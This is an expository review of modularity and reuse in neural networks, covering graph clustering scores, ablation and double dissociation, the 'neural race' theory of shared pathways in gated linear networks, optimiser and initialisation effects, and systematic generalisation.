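# Modularity and reuse of behaviours in neural networks: when gradient training produces shared parts and when it does not

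## What counts as a module, and what counts as reuse

A module in a neural network is a part that carries out one function and can be disturbed with little effect on the other parts. Reuse means that the same part performs the same function in several situations. Programmers get both by design when they write a sorting routine once and call it from many places in a program. A neural network's parts form during training, which may produce one shared part, several copies of it, or overlapping parts with no clear boundaries.

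An artificial neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It is made up of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activity. Units are arranged in layers, and the activities in one layer are the inputs to the next. The weights start out random. A training program then runs the network on examples, computes a loss (a measure of how far the outputs are from the correct answers) and works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process, often millions of times. This procedure, called gradient descent, adjusts the weights without anyone deciding which unit does what.

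Suppose a network receives four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and must output *a*+*b* and *c*+*d*. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used this task in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* to test for reuse, and found that ordinary networks mostly learned addition twice. In the simplest case, an adder is a single unit whose two incoming weights both equal 1. A network can have two adders, one wired to *a* and *b* and the other to *c* and *d*. It can also use one adder twice, but then it needs extra machinery, called routing, to bring *a* and *b* to the adder, carry the result to the first output, and then do the same for *c*, *d* and the second output. Using one adder twice also takes more time, because a unit has only one activity at once and cannot add both pairs in a single pass.

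Write *y*₁ and *y*₂ for the two outputs. A common choice of loss is the squared error, averaged over the examples:

L = average of (*y*₁ − (*a*+*b*))² + (*y*₂ − (*c*+*d*))²

L is zero for both the network with two adders and the network with one. The gradient is also zero at both, so training that reaches either solution stays there. Because L has no term for the number of adders, which solution training reaches must depend on the starting weights, how the inputs and outputs connect to the rest of the network, the choice of examples, or a penalty that the designer adds to the loss.

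### What hangs on the difference

The two networks do equally well on the training task, but they behave differently when the training data or the inputs change. Sharing saves data because every example of either sum trains a shared adder, whereas each separate adder learns only from its own pair. It can also help on new inputs. If *a* and *b* range up to 99 during training while *c* and *d* never exceed 49, a shared adder has been trained on numbers above 49, but a separate adder for *c* and *d* has not. Csordás and colleagues give a similar case in which a multiplier used for both *a*×*b* and (*c*+*d*)×*e* is trained on a wider range of operands than either expression alone would supply.

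Interference favours separate adders over a shared one. If the network is retrained so that its second output becomes *c*−*d*, a shared adder loses *a*+*b* unless something protects it, which does not happen with separate adders.

Whether sharing makes it easier to inspect a network or delete a behaviour from it depends on the behaviour. A shared adder can be inspected in one place, and removing it removes addition everywhere. With separate adders, one can delete *a*+*b* and keep *c*+*d*, but removing addition altogether requires finding every copy.

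### Structure, specialisation, reuse and redundancy

Much of the literature uses "modular" to mean several properties at once. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) defines a modular system by its wiring, as subsystems with strong connections within them and weak ones between them, then adds that the modules of a typical modular system are specialised and largely autonomous. But a network can have some of these properties without the others, as the adders show.

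*Structural modularity* is the wiring property alone: dense connections within groups of units, few between them. *Functional specialisation* means that different functions depend on different parts of the network, however these are wired. Take two-digit numbers, and let one group of units compute the last digit of both sums and pass the carries to a second group, which computes the remaining digits. Few connections cross between the groups, so the structure is modular. Yet *a*+*b* needs both groups, and so does *c*+*d*; neither group specialises in either sum. (The groups do specialise in digits. Specialisation is always relative to a list of functions, and the researcher draws up the list.)

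A network can also have functionally separate parts that are densely wired together. Suppose a network contains two adders and receives one pair of numbers at a time. Each adder has dense connections to the other, which hold the other at zero while it is idle. The two adders form a single cluster in the wiring diagram, but each sum depends on only one of them.

*Reuse* needs neither property. The units of a shared adder may connect to everything else in the network, and the two sums have no specialised parts, because both use the same adder. *Redundancy* means several parts can each perform the same function. Two separate adders make addition redundant, but if *a* and *b* reach only the first adder, the network still loses *a*+*b* when it loses that adder. If either adder can take either pair, the network can still compute both sums after losing one. Each adder is then both reusable and redundant,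 so redundancy is not simply the opposite of reuse.

Composition differs from reuse in that it means combining parts, for instance by feeding the output of an adder into a multiplier to get (*c*+*d*)×*e*. A network may reuse one adder for both pairs but be unable to compose, because it can send the adder's result only to the outputs. Or it may chain an adder and a multiplier correctly while keeping a separate adder for every expression that contains a sum. Csordás and colleagues make the same distinction, which matters for any claim about generalisation because finding a shared part does not show that the network can use it in a new combination.

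### Clustering the wiring diagram

The oldest family of measurements treats the network as a graph, with units as points and connections as edges, and looks for groups. The standard score is Q, which Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, defined for a given division into groups as

Q = Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

Here eᵢᵢ is the share of all edges that lie inside group *i*, and aᵢ is the share of all edge ends that belong to units in group *i*. If edges connected units without regard to group, the expected share inside group *i* would be aᵢ², so Q is the share of edges inside groups minus the share expected by chance.

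Take six units in two triangles, with one edge joining the triangles. There are seven edges and fourteen edge ends. Each triangle contains three edges and seven ends, so eᵢᵢ = 3/7 and aᵢ = 1/2, and

Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 5/14 ≈ 0.36

Putting all six units into one group gives Q = 0. Swapping the two units at the ends of the joining edge between groups gives Q = −3/14, which is worse than chance. The maximum for two equal groups is 0.5. Newman and Girvan report that real networks with clear communities mostly score between 0.3 and 0.7.

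A high Q on its own is weak evidence that a network is modular. Researchers normally report the highest score over all possible divisions of the network, and there are so many divisions that some will score well by chance. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* showed that even graphs with purely random edges can reach high values this way, so researchers usually compare a network with randomised versions of itself. Fortunato and Barthélemy found in *Resolution limit in community detection* that maximising Q may also miss small modules, even unambiguous ones, when the graph as a whole has many edges.

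Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, applied this kind of analysis to trained image classifiers. They used the absolute value of each weight as the strength of an edge, and replaced Q with a score called the normalised cut. Dividing this score by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads out of the cluster. (In the six-unit graph that share is 1/7.) For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer, which changes their arrangement but not their distribution. Every large network they examined that was trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, divided into clusters more easily than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions.

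Even when trained networks are more clusterable than their shuffled versions, the difference can be small. In one set of ten small networks, trained on handwritten digits with dropout (switching off random units during training) and then pruned of 90% of their weights, every network was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffles. But about 67% of a cluster's connection strength led outside it, compared with 74% after shuffling. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper with the same approach, described its trained networks as still rather monolithic in absolute terms. Five of ten networks trained on small colour photographs were less clusterable than every one of their own shuffles.

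One experiment by Filan and colleagues comes closer to testing function. They placed two images side by side and trained networks to output either the class that both images shared or the sum of two different classes. The sum requires the network to process each half. Networks trained on it were more clusterable relative to shuffled versions of themselves than networks trained on the shared class, though not in absolute terms. This is consistent with separate computations affecting a network's wiring, but it doesn't show which cluster computes what.

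Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, show how loose the link between wiring and function can be. They built networks from two halves of 100 units, gave each half one handwritten digit, and trained the whole network to return one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each half needs only one bit of information about the other's digit. They controlled how many connections ran between the halves. At Q = 0.35, about the score of the two triangles, they found little or no specialisation on any of three measures. Two of the measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than one in a hundred of the possible cross-connections remained. The networks are tiny and the task is artificial, but the result is a strong counterexample to inferring function from wiring. Forcing the structure may not help much either. *Sparse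 Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing clusterability reduces accuracy and leaves the modules without meaningful roles.

### Recording which units respond

Another approach is to record the units' activity and ignore the wiring. A researcher presents each task in turn and notes which units respond more to one task than to another. Units that respond only to *a* and *b* would then belong to the first adder.

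However, a unit's response is a poor guide to how the network uses it. A unit's activity may follow *a*+*b* closely even if nothing later in the network depends on it. Units that respond during both sums might form a shared adder, or might only register that some number is present. Grouping units by similar responses can also separate units that contribute to the same output. If *a* and *b* vary independently, a unit that reads *a* and a unit that reads *b* have uncorrelated activities, even though both are used only to compute the first output.

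Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped the units of small networks by "upstream" similarity (how the units respond to inputs) and by "downstream" similarity (how changes in the units affect the output or the loss). They used the modularity score Q to find the best grouping in each case. Different upstream measures mostly produced similar groupings, as did different downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. Researchers who report modules in a layer therefore need to say which kind of similarity they used, because the choice may well change the result.

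Many units also respond to a mixture of tasks, which researchers call mixed selectivity. A researcher who examines units one at a time will then find no modules, although different functions may still correspond to separate directions in the joint activity of many units. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found this separation in some recurrent networks.

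### Removing parts

Ablation directly tests whether a function depends on a part. The researcher removes the part, or replaces its activity with zero or some neutral value, and checks which functions suffer. If *a*+*b* fails and *c*+*d* survives, that doesn't establish that the part belongs to *a*+*b*, because *a*+*b* may just be more fragile. If its numbers are longer, for example, damage almost anywhere would impair it first. Ruling this out requires finding a second part whose removal harms *c*+*d* and spares *a*+*b*. The two results together form a double dissociation. The method comes from the study of brain injuries. In the textbook case, as *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes it, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

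For the adders, ablation gives these results:

| Network | Remove the first adder | Remove the second adder |
|---|---|---|
| Two adders, one pair each | only *a*+*b* fails | only *c*+*d* fails |
| One adder, used for both pairs | both sums fail | (there is none) |
| Two adders, either can take either pair | both sums survive | both sums survive |

Only the top row is a double dissociation. In the bottom row, both adders work, but ablation has an effect only when both are removed together. The middle row is the pattern expected from reuse, but it is ambiguous because both sums would also fail if the routing broke. Establishing reuse also requires showing that the part performs addition in both cases.

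Even a clean double dissociation is weaker evidence of modularity than it seems. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a long-standing literature showing that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks with no separable components in any strong sense. Setting activities to zero can also put the rest of the network into a state that never occurred in training, in which case some of the damage comes from the intervention itself.

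Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, used ablation to test whether clusters found from weights or from correlated activity had a functional role. They split each cluster by layer, removed one piece at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing 19 random sets of units of the same size in the same layer. Unusually many pieces were important, though the typical piece often was not. In one network trained on small colour photographs, weight-based clusters included more highly important pieces than chance would produce, but the average piece mattered less than a random set. With few exceptions, the damage was not concentrated on particular classes of image. The units in a piece did seem to respond to related input features, since a single artificial image could excite a whole piece more strongly than it could a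 random set.

Hod and colleagues present the method as a way to screen for groups that deserve a closer look, and it seems right to treat it as no more than that. It does not identify which sub-task a group performs or how the groups relate. Two groups that each contained an adder could pass these tests as easily as one shared adder.

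## Why gradient descent can favour a shared pathway

In the addition task, one adder and two adders both bring the loss to zero, so any preference for sharing must come from how training proceeds. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, derived such a preference for a simplified kind of network. A weight that takes part in many situations receives a correction from each of them, so it grows faster than a weight that takes part in only one. If a network contains a shared pathway alongside private ones, the shared pathway may remove the error before the private ones have grown much. The private pathways then stay small because there is no error left to correct.

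### Linear networks with gates

In a linear network, each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, so the whole network's output is also a weighted sum of the network's inputs, however many layers it has. This limits what such networks can compute, but mathematicians can solve the equations that describe their training.

Saxe and colleagues add switches, called gates. Their *gated deep linear network* is a graph in which each node *v* is a group of units and each edge *e* is a matrix of weights, W(e), from one group to another. The activity of a group is

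h(v) = g(v) × Σ g(e) W(e) h(source of e)

where the sum runs over the edges that lead into *v*. A gate *g* of 1 lets activity through, and a gate of 0 blocks it. The network does not learn its gates. The researcher sets them for every training example, as part of the data.

Gates let a network compute functions that no linear network can. Suppose the network receives two numbers and must output the first in one context and the second in another. Saxe and colleagues show that a single pathway that is always open learns weights of ½ and ½, so it outputs the average in both contexts. If a different pathway opens in each context, one learns the weights 1 and 0 and the other learns 0 and 1, so every answer is correct.

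A pathway here is a sequence of edges from an input to an output. During training, the weights on edge *e* change at the rate

τ dW(e)/dt = Σ (later weights)ᵀ × E(p) × (earlier weights)ᵀ

The sum has one term for every pathway *p* that runs through *e*. The earlier and later weights are those before and after *e* on *p*, ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. E(p) is the remaining error at the output multiplied by the input, averaged over the training set, with examples on which *p* is closed counted as zero.

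An edge that lies on many pathways therefore has many terms in its sum. If the terms point in the same direction, the edge changes quickly. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) applies the framework to networks with ReLU units, which turn negative totals into zero. It describes this as the only change needed to the older theory of linear networks: accounting for how often training uses each set of weights.

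### A race in a very small network

One example is a network whose input is always 1 and whose output should be 1 in each of four equally frequent contexts. It has one shared pathway, open in every context, and four private pathways, each open in one context. Each pathway has two weights in series, so its strength is their product. The output in each context is the strength of the shared pathway plus that of the context's private pathway.

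Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, give the known learning curve for a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights:

s(t) = (λ/δ) / (1 + (λ/(δs₀) − 1) e^(−2λt/τ))

Here s₀ is the starting strength. In this example λ is the average of input times target, and δ is the average of the squared input, with closed examples counting as zero. The shared pathway has λ = δ = 1. A private pathway is closed on three quarters of the examples, so it has λ = δ = ¼. If trained alone, either kind would reach a final strength of λ/δ = 1.

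If the starting strength is 0.001, the curve simplifies to 1/(1 + 999e^(−2λt/τ)). It reaches one half after ln(999)/(2λ) time constants, which is about 3.5 for the shared pathway and 13.8 for a private one. Growth is slow at first because the correction to each weight is proportional to the other weight in the pathway, and both start at about 0.03. As the weights grow, the corrections grow too, so a modest difference in rate becomes a large difference in strength. When the shared pathway reaches one half, a private pathway trained on its own would still be below 0.006.

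These times assume that each pathway trains alone. When the pathways are in one network, they all reduce the same error, which makes the outcome more lopsided. The shared pathway's proportional growth rate is always four times that of a private pathway, because it receives the same correction in four times as many examples. So when the shared pathway's strength grows by some factor, each private pathway's strength grows by only the fourth root of that factor. The shared pathway grows almost a thousandfold before the error reaches zero, while each private pathway grows about 5.6-fold. Training ends with the shared pathway at 0.994 and each private pathway at 0.006.

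Four private pathways of strength 1 and a shared pathway of strength 0 would fit the data just as well, but training from small, equal weights doesn't reach that solution.

### The routing task

Saxe and colleagues developed the argument on a larger task with *M* input domains and *M* output domains, which can be thought of as different senses and different kinds of response. The network receives an item through one input domain and must produce its description in one output domain, which gives *M*² possible routes. Each input domain has its own weights into a common first hidden layer. A single matrix connects this layer to a second hidden layer, and each output domain has its own weights from the second layer. The gates open only the relevant input and output domains, while the matrix between the hidden layers is always open.

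Each input domain trains with only *K* of the *M* output domains, so its weights are used in *K* trained routes, while the hidden matrix is used in all *KM*. The hidden matrix therefore learns faster, and by the end of long training its strength has changed √M times as much as that of the input and output weights. Simulations with *M* = 7 and *K* = 4 agreed with this prediction, particularly for the strongest components of the task.

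The same simulation had four items, each with a seven-feature description, and the network was trained on 28 of the 49 routes. Afterwards it was also correct on the other 21. A given item produced nearly the same activity in the first hidden layer whichever domain it came through, even for input domains that had never been trained with a common output domain. This explains the success on new routes. The network learns to map an input domain's items to the common code when that domain is trained with any output domain, and it learns to produce an output domain's answers from that code when that domain is trained with any input domain, so it can also connect two domains that were never paired in training.

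However, the network could also have used a dedicated pathway for each route, or one pathway for each small group of routes. To compare these arrangements, let *P* be the number of routes that share a hidden matrix, and suppose that all *M*² routes are in training. For each independent component of the task, the equations reduce to

τ dB₁/dt = (√P/M²) B₁B₂ (S − B₂B₁²D)

τ dB₂/dt = (P/M²) B₁² (S − B₂B₁²D)

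B₁ is the strength of the input and output weights, which start out equal, and B₂ is the strength of the hidden matrix. S and D correspond to λ and δ, and the bracketed term is the remaining error. The factors in front are the fraction of the examples that train each matrix. Each route supplies 1/M² of the examples, so a hidden matrix that serves *P* routes receives *P* such contributions. Those routes join √P input domains to √P output domains, so each input or output matrix receives √P contributions.

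With ten input and ten output domains, the factors are:

| Routes per hidden matrix (P) | Input and output weights (√P/M²) | Hidden matrix (P/M²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dedicated pathways) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 100 (one shared pathway) | 0.1 | 1 |

B₁ and B₂ appear in each other's equations, so fast growth in the hidden matrix also speeds up the growth of the weights on either side of it. Saxe and colleagues conclude that when several arrangements coexist in one network, the one that shares most will dominate, a process they call a neural race.

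### How many routes have to be trained

A shared pathway has less of an advantage when fewer situations use it. In the four-context example, removing two contexts would leave each private pathway at about 0.03 at the end of training, five times its strength with four contexts. In the routing task, if each input domain trains with only one output domain, each pair can also develop its own internal code, and no training example will show that the codes differ.

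In simulations with ten input and ten output domains, Saxe and colleagues found large errors on untrained routes when training covered few routes, but these errors reliably disappeared once it covered about 40%. They then repeated the test with images. They made 40 input domains from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) by rotating the pictures through different angles, and 40 output domains by shuffling the class labels, which gave 1,600 tasks. They made 100 input domains from MNIST (handwritten digits) by shuffling the pixels, and 100 output domains by shuffling the labels, which gave 10,000 tasks. In both cases, the networks performed nearly as well on untrained routes as on trained ones when training covered about 40% of the routes.

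The image tests are closer to the theory than they may appear. A linear layer can exactly undo a shuffle of pixels or labels, so the MNIST routes all need the same mapping once each domain's shuffle is undone. For the photographs, the gated network received features from a standard image network already trained on CIFAR-10. The experiments show that sharing can emerge among thousands of tasks with realistic correlations between pixels, but they give little evidence about whether it would emerge if the network also had to learn which tasks have something in common.

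The 40% figure does not seem to be constant either. It comes from simulations, and the equations above do not predict it. When Saxe and colleagues gave their MNIST networks a mildly nonlinear function that shrinks negative totals to a hundredth of their size, 25% of the routes was enough. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a similar network with seven domains on each side. They trained it on only two output domains per input domain, or 14 of the 49 routes, and ordinary gradient descent still learned a mapping that worked on all 49.

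### Taking away the speed advantage

Dragutinović and colleagues also tested whether speed is what matters by changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. They used Muon, which some developers of large language models have recently adopted. Muon splits the gradient for each weight matrix into independent components and rescales them all to about the same size, so a component that fourteen routes reinforce moves no faster than one that a single route reinforces. In the equations above, this removes the advantage of a large *P*.

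On the routing task, a simplified version called spectral gradient descent reached practically zero loss on the trained routes, as ordinary gradient descent did, but failed on the untrained ones. Ordinary training left a hidden matrix with about four significant components, the number the task requires, while the spectral version left many more. The network and the task were the same, so this is good evidence that unequal learning speeds produce the sharing in this task.

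In a second experiment, without supplied gates, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The network trained with ordinary gradient descent handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the familiar step of 2, whereas the network trained with Muon did poorly on −2. The Muon-trained network's two attention heads (parts that move information between positions in a sequence) also contributed more equally, which fits the idea that it had learned the steps more separately. Confirming this would require ablation or a similar test to establish which steps depend on which head.

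All of these experiments ran in minutes on one processor, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open what happens at larger scale. The choice of optimiser matters when applying the race argument to language models, because ordinary gradient descent is unstable in large-scale training. Developers have usually used another optimiser, Adam, which the theory does not cover either.

### Why the starting weights must be small

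The shared pathway dominates less when the pathways start out stronger. If every pathway in the four-context example starts at a strength of 0.1 instead of 0.001, the shared pathway has to grow only about eightfold to remove the error. In the same time, each private pathway grows by a factor of 1.7. Training ends with the shared pathway at 0.83 and each private one at 0.17, so the private pathway supplies about a sixth of the output in each context.

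The size of the starting weights affects how a wide network learns. With large starting weights, a layer already computes many random features of its inputs, and the network can fit the training data with tiny adjustments to its weights. Researchers call this the lazy or kernel regime, because the network behaves like a kernel machine, an older kind of learning method in which the measure of similarity between examples is fixed in advance. With small starting weights, the network has to learn its features from the task. In this rich or feature-learning regime, the loss tends to fall in stages as the network learns one component of the task after another.

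Saxe and colleagues trained the routing network with a range of starting weight scales. The network learned the trained routes perfectly at every scale, but it gave correct answers on untrained routes only when the starting weights were small. With large weights, each input domain kept its random initial code, so an output domain that had learned to decode one input domain's code could not decode another's. In the image tasks, accuracy on trained routes was also good at every scale, and transfer to untrained routes again appeared only with small starting weights.

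Whether learning is rich or lazy depends on the relative scale of different layers as well as the overall scale. *Get rich quick* (2024) examines this effect. In two-layer linear networks, layers with similar scales lead to rich learning, while layers with very different scales tend to lead to lazy learning. In nonlinear networks, an imbalance can push training towards either regime. *Get rich quick* and *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) both describe a widespread belief that the rich regime accounts for some of the success of networks in practical use. If that is right, the conditions for a race may be common, though one would have to check the particular network.

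### Where the assumptions matter

The equations also assume that every route needs the same mapping. Corrections from different contexts add up only if they agree. If two contexts in the four-context network require an output of 1 and the other two require −1, the average correction to the shared pathway is zero, so it never starts to grow. If three contexts require 1 and the fourth requires −1, then λ for the shared pathway is ¾ − ¼ = ½. That is still twice the value for a private pathway, so the shared pathway grows first, but it grows towards a strength of ½, which is wrong in all four contexts. The private pathways then have to correct it. A pathway shared by many contexts can therefore still learn slowly or learn the wrong mapping if those contexts require different outputs.

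Any matrix is a sum of components, each of which links one input pattern to one output pattern with a certain strength (the patterns are its singular vectors and the strengths its singular values). To reduce the matrix equations to equations for single numbers, Saxe and colleagues also assume that all routes out of an input domain have the same input patterns, that all routes into an output domain have the same output patterns, and that the starting weights line up with these patterns. Otherwise the components interact, and the race can't be analysed separately for each one. The prediction of a winner depends on this assumption, but the rule that corrections add up over pathways does not.

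Random starting weights do not line up in this way. This did little harm in the routing task, where simulations from small random weights closely followed the predicted curve, but the effect on networks in general is less clear. Linear theories often assume "balanced" starting weights, meaning that neighbouring layers satisfy W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), there is no reason to expect this of standard networks with practical starting weights. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) offers a partial solution, limited to deep linear networks with fixed gates. In these networks, depth spreads the singular values apart, which aligns the patterns of successive layers. Training then approximately follows the simpler equations, even if the weights were not aligned beforehand.

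The routing task's largest simplification is probably that the researcher supplies the gates, which tell the network which domains to connect, even on routes it has never practised. The networks in which Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber found separate adders were not given gates and would have had to learn the routing as well.

Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, use gradient descent to learn the gates. Their network adds up the outputs of several weight matrices, each multiplied by its own adjustable gate. Training alternates between tasks, staying on each for a while, with no signal that identifies the task or marks the switch. Gradient descent changes the gates faster than the weights, and penalties keep the gates from becoming negative and their total size near 1.

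Under these conditions, each matrix came to specialise in one task, and the gates learned to select the right one. Specialisation and gating reinforce each other. When a matrix fits one task better than another, a change of task produces a strong correction to its gate. Once that gate closes, the matrix receives smaller corrections and keeps what it has learned. Without the difference in speed and the penalties, the gates never learned to select different matrices for different tasks, and both matrices learned each new task by overwriting the last. Longer blocks of the same task also helped, even with the same total training time.

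Sandbrink and colleagues chose tasks that call for unrelated outputs, so a shared pathway had no common mapping to learn. The separation of tasks therefore doesn't contradict the race argument. The network could still reuse what it had learned. After training on three tasks, it quickly learned new ones whose correct output was the sum of two old outputs, because it could open two gates at once with little change to its weights. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* reports a comparable separation on photographs. A learned router sent each image to one group of units, and the groups specialised by image class while accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Neither experiment tests the race argument, which concerns competition between shared and private pathways on tasks with a common mapping.

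## When theory predicts separate modules, and when mixed ones

In the routing task, researchers supplied the gates that opened and closed each pathway. ReLU units already have gates, in effect, because on any one example each unit either acts linearly or outputs zero. *Make Haste Slowly* uses this to translate ReLU networks into gated linear ones. The translation is always possible, because each unit's on-off pattern can be copied into a gate, but it explains something only when a few patterns cover all the units.

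One of its examples shows how speed determines the pattern. There are four training examples with three inputs each. The first two inputs are each 1 or −1, and the answer is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. The third input is Δ on the positive examples and −Δ on the negative ones, so a network could rely on it alone. The network could have two pathways, one open on both positive examples and one open on both negative examples, or it could have four, one for each example.

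The pathway with the larger λ, the correlation between inputs and targets, learns faster. In a pathway that serves both positive examples, the first two inputs cancel, so λ = Δ/2. In a pathway that serves a single example, nothing cancels, so λ = √(2+Δ²)/4. The two are equal at Δ = √(2/3), about 0.82. A ReLU network with 128 hidden units closely followed whichever arrangement was faster at each value of Δ. Below 0.82, it behaved as if it had a separate pathway for each example, even though one shared linear rule would have fitted all four.

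### Overlapping pathways

In a larger task, the network receives signals for an item and one of three contexts, and must output the item's properties. It should output one block of properties in every context, and each of three other blocks in only one context. *Make Haste Slowly* finds that a ReLU network with one hidden layer behaves like four pathways on this task. One pathway is open in all three contexts and learns the average output. Each of the other three is open in two contexts. A gated network with these four pathways reproduced the ReLU network's loss and outputs throughout training.

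Take a property that an item should show only in context 1. Its average over the contexts is 1/3, so the common pathway outputs 1/3 everywhere. (The common pathway also reads the context signal, which this example leaves out.) Only one set of outputs from the other pathways then gives the right totals:

| Context | Common pathway | Open in 1 and 2 | Open in 1 and 3 | Open in 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
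| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | closed | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | closed | −2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | closed | 1/3 | −2/3 | 0 |

The pathway for contexts 2 and 3 is never open in context 1, yet it has the largest output for context 1's property because it cancels the other pathways' errors. Each hidden unit responds in more than one context, but the units fall into a few groups with definite roles. *Make Haste Slowly* calls this structured mixed selectivity.

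Ablation could easily mislead a researcher here. Removing the pathway for contexts 1 and 2 harms performance in context 2 but not in context 3, and removing the pathway for contexts 1 and 3 does the reverse. This is a double dissociation between contexts 2 and 3, even though each pathway also serves context 1.

Part of the explanation is that a ReLU unit can have only certain gates. For example, it can't be on for item A in context 1 and item B in context 2 but off for the other two pairings. The unit's total is an item weight plus a context weight, so the two "on" totals add up to the same four weights as the two "off" totals. That sum would have to be both positive and not positive. *Make Haste Slowly* concludes that a useful unit in this task must open according to the context alone, or for one item in one context.

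Of the arrangements that remain, training produces the one that learns fastest. When a pathway has many inputs and outputs, λ is the largest singular value of the table of correlations between them, and removing a row or column never raises it. For example, if an output has a correlation of 1 with each of two inputs, the singular value is √2, and it falls to 1 when one input is removed. Pathways therefore learn fastest when they use every input and output, which is why each one also produces outputs for properties that its contexts do not need. Leaving out examples would also slow the common pathway, because its outputs are all positive and every example adds to the correlation.

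The other pathways could each open in one context or in two. *Make Haste Slowly* simulated both options and found that the two-context version learned faster and matched the ReLU network. The conclusion that there are no context-specific units therefore rests partly on a simulation of this particular dataset. The two-context version probably learned faster because, until the common pathway has removed the error that all contexts share, a pathway open in two contexts receives corrections for that error from twice as many examples as a pathway open in one.

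Pathways overlap more when there are more contexts. A pathway can help distinguish the contexts only if it is closed in at least one of them, and closing it in only one loses the fewest examples. In the tests with three, four and five contexts, each context pathway was open in all but one context.

Adding a second hidden layer also increased sharing. The second layer could do the gating, so every unit in the first layer stayed on for every example, and all contexts shared that layer. The context pathways in the second layer were again open in two out of three contexts, even though the added depth allowed more complicated gates. These networks matched the gated network less closely than before. Across 100 runs, they reached the stages of training at different times and did not always learn exactly the best features.

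### Where sharing harms generalisation

Learning quickly on the training examples does not guarantee good answers on new ones. Jarvis and colleagues examined this with objects that have three binary features (size, shape and colour), which give eight possible objects. A linear network receives an object's features and signals that identify the object. It must output left or right turns that depend on the features, and an action unique to the object.

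The network can work out the turns from the features or look them up from the identity signals. Both methods fit the training data, but identity signals don't help with objects the network has never seen. Jarvis and colleagues call a mapping systematic if the turns depend only on the features and the features don't influence the unique actions.

A systematic mapping takes much less data to learn. The whole dataset has eight independent patterns, so a network must train on all eight objects to learn it, while the features alone have only three. If each feature takes the value 1 or −1, the eight objects form four pairs of opposites, and a network that learns from the features in isolation needs objects from three different pairs. Three objects chosen at random meet this condition 57% of the time (32 of 56 possible choices), four do 91% of the time (64 of 70), and five always do.

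Jarvis and colleagues prove that an ordinary linear network never learns the systematic mapping on any dataset of this kind, although the network could represent that mapping. Gradient descent corrects every weight whose input was active when an error occurred. Suppose that each object has one identity signal of strength 1 and that the weights start near zero. For a given turn, gradient descent corrects the relevant feature's weight on all eight objects, but corrects each identity signal's weight only on its own object. The feature's weight therefore settles at 8/9, and each object's identity signal supplies the remaining 1/9 of the answer.

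Under this strict definition, a network that takes 8/9 of its answer from the features is not systematic, though it may generalise fairly well. The failure worsens as the identity signals become stronger or more numerous. With three per object, as in the simulation that Jarvis and colleagues show, they supply 3/11 of the answer.

Building the network from modules solves the problem only if the division is exact. If one module produces the turns and another produces the unique actions, but both receive all the inputs, the turns still depend partly on the identity signals. The mapping becomes systematic when one module connects only features to turns and the other connects only identity signals to unique actions. In practice, someone would have to know this division in advance, or the network would have to discover it. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to recognise red,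 which also learns to respond to a Ferrari logo if many of the red images contain one.

They also tested the idea on images of three handwritten digits, using convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across an image). The networks had to output each digit separately and identify the full three-digit number from 1,000 possibilities. One network shared its layers between both kinds of output, and the other used two parallel halves. Only the divided network's digit-by-digit answers generalised well. Both halves received the whole image, so the network was divided by output only. The experiment supports the claim that the outputs interfere in a shared layer, and it suggests that even a partial division can help.

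This is consistent with the routing task. Sharing made untrained routes work there because every route needed the same mapping, whereas here a shared layer also learns facts about individual objects, which do not transfer.

### The energy cost of a mixed code

Neither of these theories puts a price on activity. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, asked which code is cheapest when activity costs energy. Their network must represent several variables *s* with activities *z* that are never negative, and must be able to recover every variable exactly:

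z = W_in s + b_in,  s = W_out z + b_out,  z ≥ 0

Among the codes that satisfy this, they look for the one that minimises average squared activity plus a penalty on squared weights. They call a code modular if each unit depends on at most one variable.

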